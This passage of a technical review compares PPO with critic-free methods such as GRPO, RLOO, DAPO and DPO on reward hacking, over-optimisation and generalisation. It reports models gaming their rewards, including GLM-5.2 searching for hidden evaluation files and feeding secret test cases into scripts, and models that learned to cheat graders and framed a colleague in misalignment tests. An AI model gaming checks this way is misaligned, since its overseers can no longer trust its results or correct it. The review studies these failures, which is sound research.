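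Models trained with GRPO hacked the reward in 48 to 53% of their outputs, and those trained with RLOO did so in 67 to 68%. DAPO's rank among the three methods changed with model size, as its rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 48.5% in the middle one and 45.5% in the largest. All three methods used groups of eight.

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. The example above shows how that could work, but their DAPO result suggests dilution isn't the full explanation, since DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and hacked as often as RLOO at 2 billion parameters. They attribute DAPO's improvement in larger models to its looser upper clipping limit, but their listed settings include only one clipping limit, 0.2.

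The gap between GRPO and RLOO may also reflect how quickly each method learns. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and training lasted only two passes over 500 questions. RLOO's hacking rate was almost identical at every model size, which suggests a ceiling. The judge does not count a proper refusal of a risky question as a hack, so a model that refuses everything would score well below 100%, possibly around 67%. GRPO might have reached that rate with more training.

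The runs also applied the KL penalty differently. The RLOO run subtracted it from the reward, while the GRPO run kept it in the loss. Dividing by a standard deviation of 1.98 halves the reward's weight but not the penalty's, so in a group like the one above, GRPO's penalty was about twice as strong relative to the reward. A run with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would have helped separate these causes.

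Yao and colleagues found that critic-free methods can differ a good deal from one another, but they did not test PPO or any other method with a critic, so their results don't show where PPO would rank. If division within the group protected GRPO, PPO would lack that protection, since it usually normalises over the whole batch.

Changing the reward made about as much difference as changing the algorithm. In separate GRPO runs, Yao and colleagues replaced a reward based mainly on whether the model refused with one that also compared its answer with a reference. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5% in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a keyword check for details of the image raised the rates to 27.7% and 14.1%, probably because the policy could satisfy the check by naming objects without using them in its answer.

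### Phantom advantages in groups that all fail

The last row of the normalisation table describes a real failure. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. When every response in a group is wrong, the shortest one scores best. If the rewards in such a group run from −0.30 to −0.05, Dr. GRPO's advantages stay within about ±0.12, much smaller than the roughly ±0.7 in a group with both right and wrong answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the all-wrong group's advantages to about ±1.4. Yu calls these phantom advantages because they push the policy hard but carry no information about which answers are correct.

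Accuracy started at about 71.5%. After 40 updates with GRPO, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and the collapsed models wrote only a few tokens per response. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, accuracy ended at 71.8%. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to zero with GRPO but rose from 51.2% to 67.5% with Dr. GRPO. The Dr. GRPO results are single runs, but the gaps are far too large to be ordinary noise.

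The model's early responses were long enough to incur nearly the full length penalty, so its average reward began at roughly 0.4, and it fell close to zero after the collapse. This is not quite reward hacking, because the policy was earning less of the stated reward. The normalisation had made training follow a different objective. The argument that all these methods pursue the same reward therefore applies to RLOO, Dr. GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$, but not to GRPO with this normalisation.

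Dynamic sampling can prevent the collapse if it filters groups by correctness rather than by shaped reward. When Yu's filter removed groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, accuracy held at 75.4%. When it removed groups whose shaped rewards were all equal, it caught almost none of the harmful groups, and accuracy ended at 4.0%. *DAPO*'s published recipe filters by correctness. Switching that setting to shaped reward in the DAPO training code lowered final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0%, with no error message.

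The damage depends on how often every answer in a group is wrong and on what the extra reward term encourages. A 7-billion-parameter model on the easier problems had at most one all-wrong group in 32, so there was little chance for the extra term to be amplified. Rewarding longer wrong answers did not cause a collapse either, probably because a padded response still contains an answer and an extremely short one doesn't.

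Yu did not run PPO. Normalising over a whole batch should keep small length differences small as long as the batch contains both successes and failures. If nearly every rollout failed, batch normalisation could magnify these differences too. Developers can avoid the problem without bringing back a critic, because dropping the division or filtering on correctness was enough in these experiments.

### Several rewards added together

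Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for style. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO then mostly optimizes the reward that varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. In a large group, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the second reward and 0.20 with the first.

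They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more. A Llama model of 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simple English paraphrase with a readability score of 0.99 out of 1. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. The last column of the table shows how often a language model judge preferred the result to the starting model's translation, which neither reward measured directly:

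| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Models trained with GRPO hacked the readability score, which rose while their translations got worse. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO in four of the five combinations of model and language, but worse than MO-GRPO in all five.

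The use of groups is only part of the cause, because RLOO and PPO also learn from the summed reward, and its most variable component dominates there too. The same remedy can also be applied to PPO by rescaling each reward over the batch before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues tested only group methods, so their results don't show whether a critic would have reduced this failure or made it worse.

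### When the critic supplies the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with PPO on mathematics and froze it. They then used its prediction at the end of each response as the reward, with no verifier, and also used the frozen critic as the baseline. They call this method reward-free policy optimization (RFPO).

The critic ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 96% of the time, partly by identifying easy problems. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, it scored longer ones lower. In an early run that used the critic's raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 updates. The critic's average score rose to 70 percentage points above the true success rate, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

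Li and colleagues then subtracted a correction for length. With the full correction, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, above the 25.0% that PPO reached with a real verifier, but then fell below its starting point to 16.2%. The correction left a slight preference for longer responses, which the policy exploited instead. By update 250, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about two, and nearly all responses reached the length limit. The peak is the best of many noisy tests on 30 problems, so the gain over PPO is uncertain, but the decline is clear.

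The stable version of RFPO converts the corrected score to 0 or 1, so a response earns nothing extra once it passes the threshold. This version reached 41.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, against 41.8% for PPO with a verifier and 40.0% for the starting model. Some exploitation remained. The share of responses that the frozen critic accepted exceeded the true success rate by at most one percentage point at first, and by about five points after 300 updates.

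One of the ablations is the closest thing to a matched test of a critic against a group baseline. Li and colleagues kept the exploitable continuous reward and replaced the critic baseline with group-relative advantages:

| | Frozen critic as baseline | Group-relative advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy, AIME 2026 | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| Final accuracy, AIME 2026 | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Update with the best average accuracy | 110 | 40 |
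| Over 90% of responses at the length limit from | update 231 | update 150 |
| Change in response length | +33.6% | +33.4% |

Both runs improved by about the same amount, then lost those gains and ended at nearly the same level. The group-relative run improved and declined sooner. This fits the view that the baseline changes how fast the policy exploits a reward, but not whether it does. Li and colleagues suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation increased the length correction's share of the advantage.

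The comparison has only one run on each side, and its critic is unusual because it never trains on the new policy's rollouts and supplies both the reward and the baseline. Near the end of a response, the reward and baseline almost cancel, so most of the advantage comes from the length correction. An ordinary critic that learns alongside the policy, with a separate verifier supplying the reward, could behave quite differently.

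### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO on fixed pairs has no critic and no reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise its objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses. As the policies moved away from the reference model, summary quality rose and then fell, often within the first pass over the data. PPO shows the same rise and fall when it trains too long against a learned reward model.

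A likely reason is that DPO's loss can move probability towards responses unlike those in the dataset, as it did in Xu and colleagues' simulation. Removing the critic and the separate reward model therefore doesn't eliminate over-optimisation. These experiments predate most reasoning models and do not isolate the effect of removing the critic.

### Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) brought back a critic for GLM-5.2 because its agents' attempts had become too long to compare in groups. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the new model also hacked its rewards more often during training than GLM-5.1 had. The Decoder gives Z.ai's examples in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. The model downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands that found secret test cases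 and fed them into a script.

This evidence doesn't show that the critic caused the hacking. GLM-5.2 trained on longer tasks with a larger context window, which gave it more chances to explore, and it was a more capable programmer. Any of these differences could raise the hacking rate even if the algorithm stayed the same. Z.ai attributes the problem to pass-or-fail rewards that an agent can earn without writing better code. It has not published a GRPO run on the same tasks.

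Z.ai's remedy also did not depend on the critic. Rules flag suspicious actions, and a language model then judges the intent behind them. If it finds cheating, the system blocks only that action and returns a dummy result, and the rollout continues. These checks add information that the pass-or-fail reward lacks, which a reliable correction requires under Moya and colleagues' theorem.

### The missing experiment

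There appears to be no published experiment that trains PPO with an ordinary learned critic and a critic-free method on the same exploitable reward and compares how much they hack. The experiment would not be hard to set up. Programming tasks would suit it, with a visible set of tests that determines the reward, a hidden set that measures correctness, and a known loophole in the first. Four methods would be enough to separate the main causes:

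| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| PPO with λ = 1 against RLOO | a learned baseline instead of a group mean |
| PPO with λ = 1 against PPO with a slightly lower λ | bootstrapping |
| RLOO against GRPO | division by the group's standard deviation |

To isolate the critic's effect, a comparison of PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and RLOO would have to match everything else, including the clipping, the KL penalty, the length averaging and the number of rollouts per update. Researchers should tune each method's learning rate on a version of the tasks without the loophole, because otherwise a method could look safe only because it learns slowly. For the same reason, they should compare hacking rates at equal reward as well as after equal numbers of rollouts. If the two methods hack equally often whenever their rewards are equal, the critic affects only how quickly the hacking develops.

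The experiment would need many repeated runs, because finding an exploit is partly luck. If each rollout has the same small chance of containing the exploit, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to its mean, and even ten runs per method leave a standard error of about a third of the mean. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by first fine-tuning the starting model to use the exploit in, for example, 1% of its responses. Those runs would measure how fast each method spreads a known exploit, so some runs should still start from the original model to measure discovery. The tasks should include long agent rollouts as well as short programs, since a critic can change credit assignment most when the exploit is one command among hundreds.

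## Whether dropping the critic changes how learned behaviour generalises

Generalisation covers several effects. A model trained on some mathematics problems may get better at others, it may learn many routes to an answer or settle on one, and a habit from training, such as cheating on tests, may spread to settings unlike the training tasks. Researchers have compared PPO with critic-free methods on accuracy and variety of solutions, though almost only in mathematics. No one appears to have compared them on the spread of habits.

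### Accuracy on problems outside the training set

The most useful comparison comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six algorithms, of which only PPO had a critic. Every run used the same 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They tested each model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which they count as out of domain. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

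| Method | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | MATH500, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 34.5 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 74.4 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 75.0 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 96.4 |

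In single attempts on MATH500, the six methods score within 2.1 points of one another, with PPO third. All of them gained about 40 points over the starting model. Each method has only one score, with no error bars, so the differences are too small to rank them.

Some of the 40-point gain probably comes from learning the expected answer format. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that their untrained model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted any boxed expression that matched the right answer.

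The length of training mattered about as much as the algorithm. Between updates 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the Omni-MATH test problems and from 74.4% to 76.3% on MATH500. Most of the gain from those 300 updates didn't carry over, even to test problems from the same collection.

MATH500 is a weak test of generalisation because it also consists of mathematics problems, which are much easier than those in the training set. There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In the SP³O experiments, ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO on general reasoning, but PPO with the improved critic did better than both. How the critic was trained therefore mattered more in those experiments than whether there was one.

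### Pass@k and the range of problems a model can solve

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ responses includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

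Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large $k$ depends on how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model could solve 23 problems, and its trained version could solve 19 of those and no others. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the researchers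 read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found at least one valid solution to most of those problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not add new ones.

The critic made little difference when Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms. With 256 attempts at each Omni-MATH test problem, PPO scored the same as RLOO and 0.9 points higher than GRPO. All six scores were within 2.7 points of one another, whereas training GRPO for 300 more updates lowered its score by 4.4 points. They report the longer run only for GRPO, so a critic might still slow the decline.

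Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, provide a second comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with PPO and GRPO, and also with only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256:

| Method | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
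| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Only correct responses | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Only wrong responses | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

PPO did slightly better than GRPO on MATH and worse on AIME, where it solved two fewer of the 30 problems at 256 attempts each. Learning only from wrong responses preserved the starting model's range on all three benchmarks, while learning only from correct ones narrowed it.

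### How a baseline could affect diversity

The last two rows of that table test two extreme baselines. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 gives correct responses a weight of +1 and wrong ones 0, while a baseline of 1 gives them 0 and −1. Neither baseline depends on the response, so both have the same average gradient, yet their MATH scores ended 5.7 points apart at 256 attempts. The gap must come from something the average gradient doesn't capture, such as the small number of responses per prompt, several gradient steps on the same batch, or the optimiser's rescaling.

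Zhu and colleagues start their explanation with single tokens. Raising the probability of a sampled token takes probability from every alternative, including those that lead to other valid solutions. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response gives probability to the alternatives, mostly to those the model already favours. For example, if the penalised token had a probability of 0.6 and two others had 0.3 and 0.1, the score of the more likely alternative would rise three times as much as the other's.

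A critic could therefore change diversity even when it adds no bias. Subtracting a group mean always gives correct and wrong responses equal total weight. A critic that overestimates a prompt's expected reward puts more weight on penalising wrong responses, and one that underestimates it puts more on reinforcing correct ones. Neither Yue's nor Zhu's team measured whether this happens.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that PPO's entropy, the policy's uncertainty about its next token, rose slightly late in training, while GRPO's did not. They suggest the critic's finer-grained credit assignment may be the reason, but comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Other settings can also raise entropy. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, for example, only PPO had an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards uncertainty.

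### Whether training adds new solutions

The loss of diversity predates training with verifiers. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs less varied. In their June 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from this loss of diversity.

They argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. A problem with a 2% success rate already has a pass@256 of 99.4%, so making its solution more reliable hardly raises the score. But the updates that do this concentrate probability on fewer solutions, which can make other problems unsolvable. In their run, the share of training weight on problems the policy solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6.

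Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Part of the gain may be chance, since a problem that the starting model solves 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Their second experiment avoids some of this doubt, because pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two hard benchmarks when they updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight attempts.

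GRPO and RLOO skip those problems. With a critic and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong response gets an advantage of $-V(s_t)$, so the policy can still learn from it. But an accurate critic predicts a value near zero for a problem the policy almost never solves. The penalty is then tiny, so a critic is not an obvious remedy.

Chen and colleagues' remedy for the narrowing works without a learned critic. It gives most weight to problems the policy rarely solves, including those where every response fails. Compared with the starting model, it raised pass@256 by 0.4 and 0.2 points on two benchmarks, left it unchanged on a third, and raised it by 10 points on AIME 2025, where ten points is three problems. This is good evidence that developers can avoid the narrowing, but weaker evidence that training greatly widens the range of problems a model can solve. The remedy also lowered pass@1 by about one to three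 points compared with GRPO on the two benchmarks closest to ordinary competition mathematics.

Other replies in 2026 also look for the cause in the training problems and the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training cannot move past the limit because problems with no correct responses provide no successful reasoning to reinforce, and it proposes a curriculum. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) aims to keep solutions varied on problems near the limit while letting training settle on one solution to each easy problem.

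In *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 2.1 points after reinforcement learning, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. In a set of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem, so "decisive", the paper's description of this small test, is too strong. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gives rather than how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

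The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* interprets the dispute in terms of how far a task is from the model's existing abilities. In this view, training mostly sharpens what the model can already do well, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. Yue and colleagues also allow for that possibility. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer in a single turn, and they suggest that longer training and agents that act over many turns could get further.

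### DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar text

Researchers test how well DPO's implicit reward (the policy's own log ratios) generalises by using it to rank unseen pairs of responses and comparing its accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained a separate reward model and DPO's implicit one on the same dataset and tested them on others. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training set. On data that differed from it, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons in the main experiment, and DPO's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

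The difference also affected the trained policy. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either the separate reward model or the implicit reward to label the new responses. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the type of shift matters. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on chat preferences or on mathematics, and measured how often each reward ranked the better response higher:

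| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | the same chat responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

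The implicit reward is much worse when the wording changes, but not when the subject changes. Models trained on chat even ranked mathematics and code better with the implicit reward, which is evidence against the simple claim that DPO generalises badly.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how each reward is calculated. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the text, which is often similar for sentences with the same meaning. The implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the specific tokens in the response. Making "I agree" more likely can make another way of agreeing less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. In a small test with statements to agree or disagree with, the implicit reward ranked the training responses perfectly but ranked only about 2% of reworded pairs correctly, while the separate reward model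 ranked all the reworded pairs correctly.

They also rule out an explanation like Swamy and colleagues', that learning to write a good response is harder than learning to judge one. A 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a graph once, with 99.3% accuracy from its implicit reward, but it could not produce a correct one. Difficulty in writing may still limit the policy, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward ranks responses badly.

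None of this is a cost of dropping the critic, since GRPO and RLOO can use the same separate reward model as PPO.

### Habits that spread beyond the training tasks

In emergent misalignment, a narrow bad habit turns into broadly harmful behaviour. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in its coding environments also behaved badly on unrelated tests. The follow-up experiments vary the model, the prompts and the penalties but not the presence of a critic, so the critic's effect is untested.

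Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, using only DAPO. The models learned of three exploits either from the prompt or from invented documents in an earlier stage of training. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. A comparison of algorithms would need many runs to detect an effect smaller than this 26-point gap.

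The documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its model.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents and used more varied coding environments. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat, and sometimes cheated in new environments, but showed almost none of the wider misalignment. The same two models did become misaligned after supervised training on insecure code. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general character, but they say their training may also have been too short or poorly tuned.

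OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found a difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, with misalignment appearing in far fewer steps under supervised training. The comparison is rough because one step of each can contain very different amounts of information. Switching between supervised and reinforcement learning is also a much larger change of method than replacing one baseline with another.

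The training prompt can also determine how far a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four habits under 15 system prompts. Habits spread further when the prompt left the model's internal state close to its default. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could exploit. The trained model cheated in about half its responses under the training prompt and just as often under a prompt that forbade cheating.

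A penalty for changing the model's behaviour under its default prompt reduced cheating to at most 0.2% everywhere, including under the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but lost more than half of that gain under the training prompt. In this experiment, a different penalty was enough to prevent cheating without changing the baseline.

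A critic could plausibly make learned behaviour generalise more narrowly or more broadly. An accurate critic would give most of the credit for a successful cheat to the command that fooled the grader, and little to any reasoning in which the model describes itself as a cheater. That might keep the habit narrow. But the critic might also teach the exploit sooner, leaving more of the run to reinforce it. Taking models from the proposed reward-hacking experiment that cheat at equal rates, and testing them on unrelated tasks, would separate the two effects.
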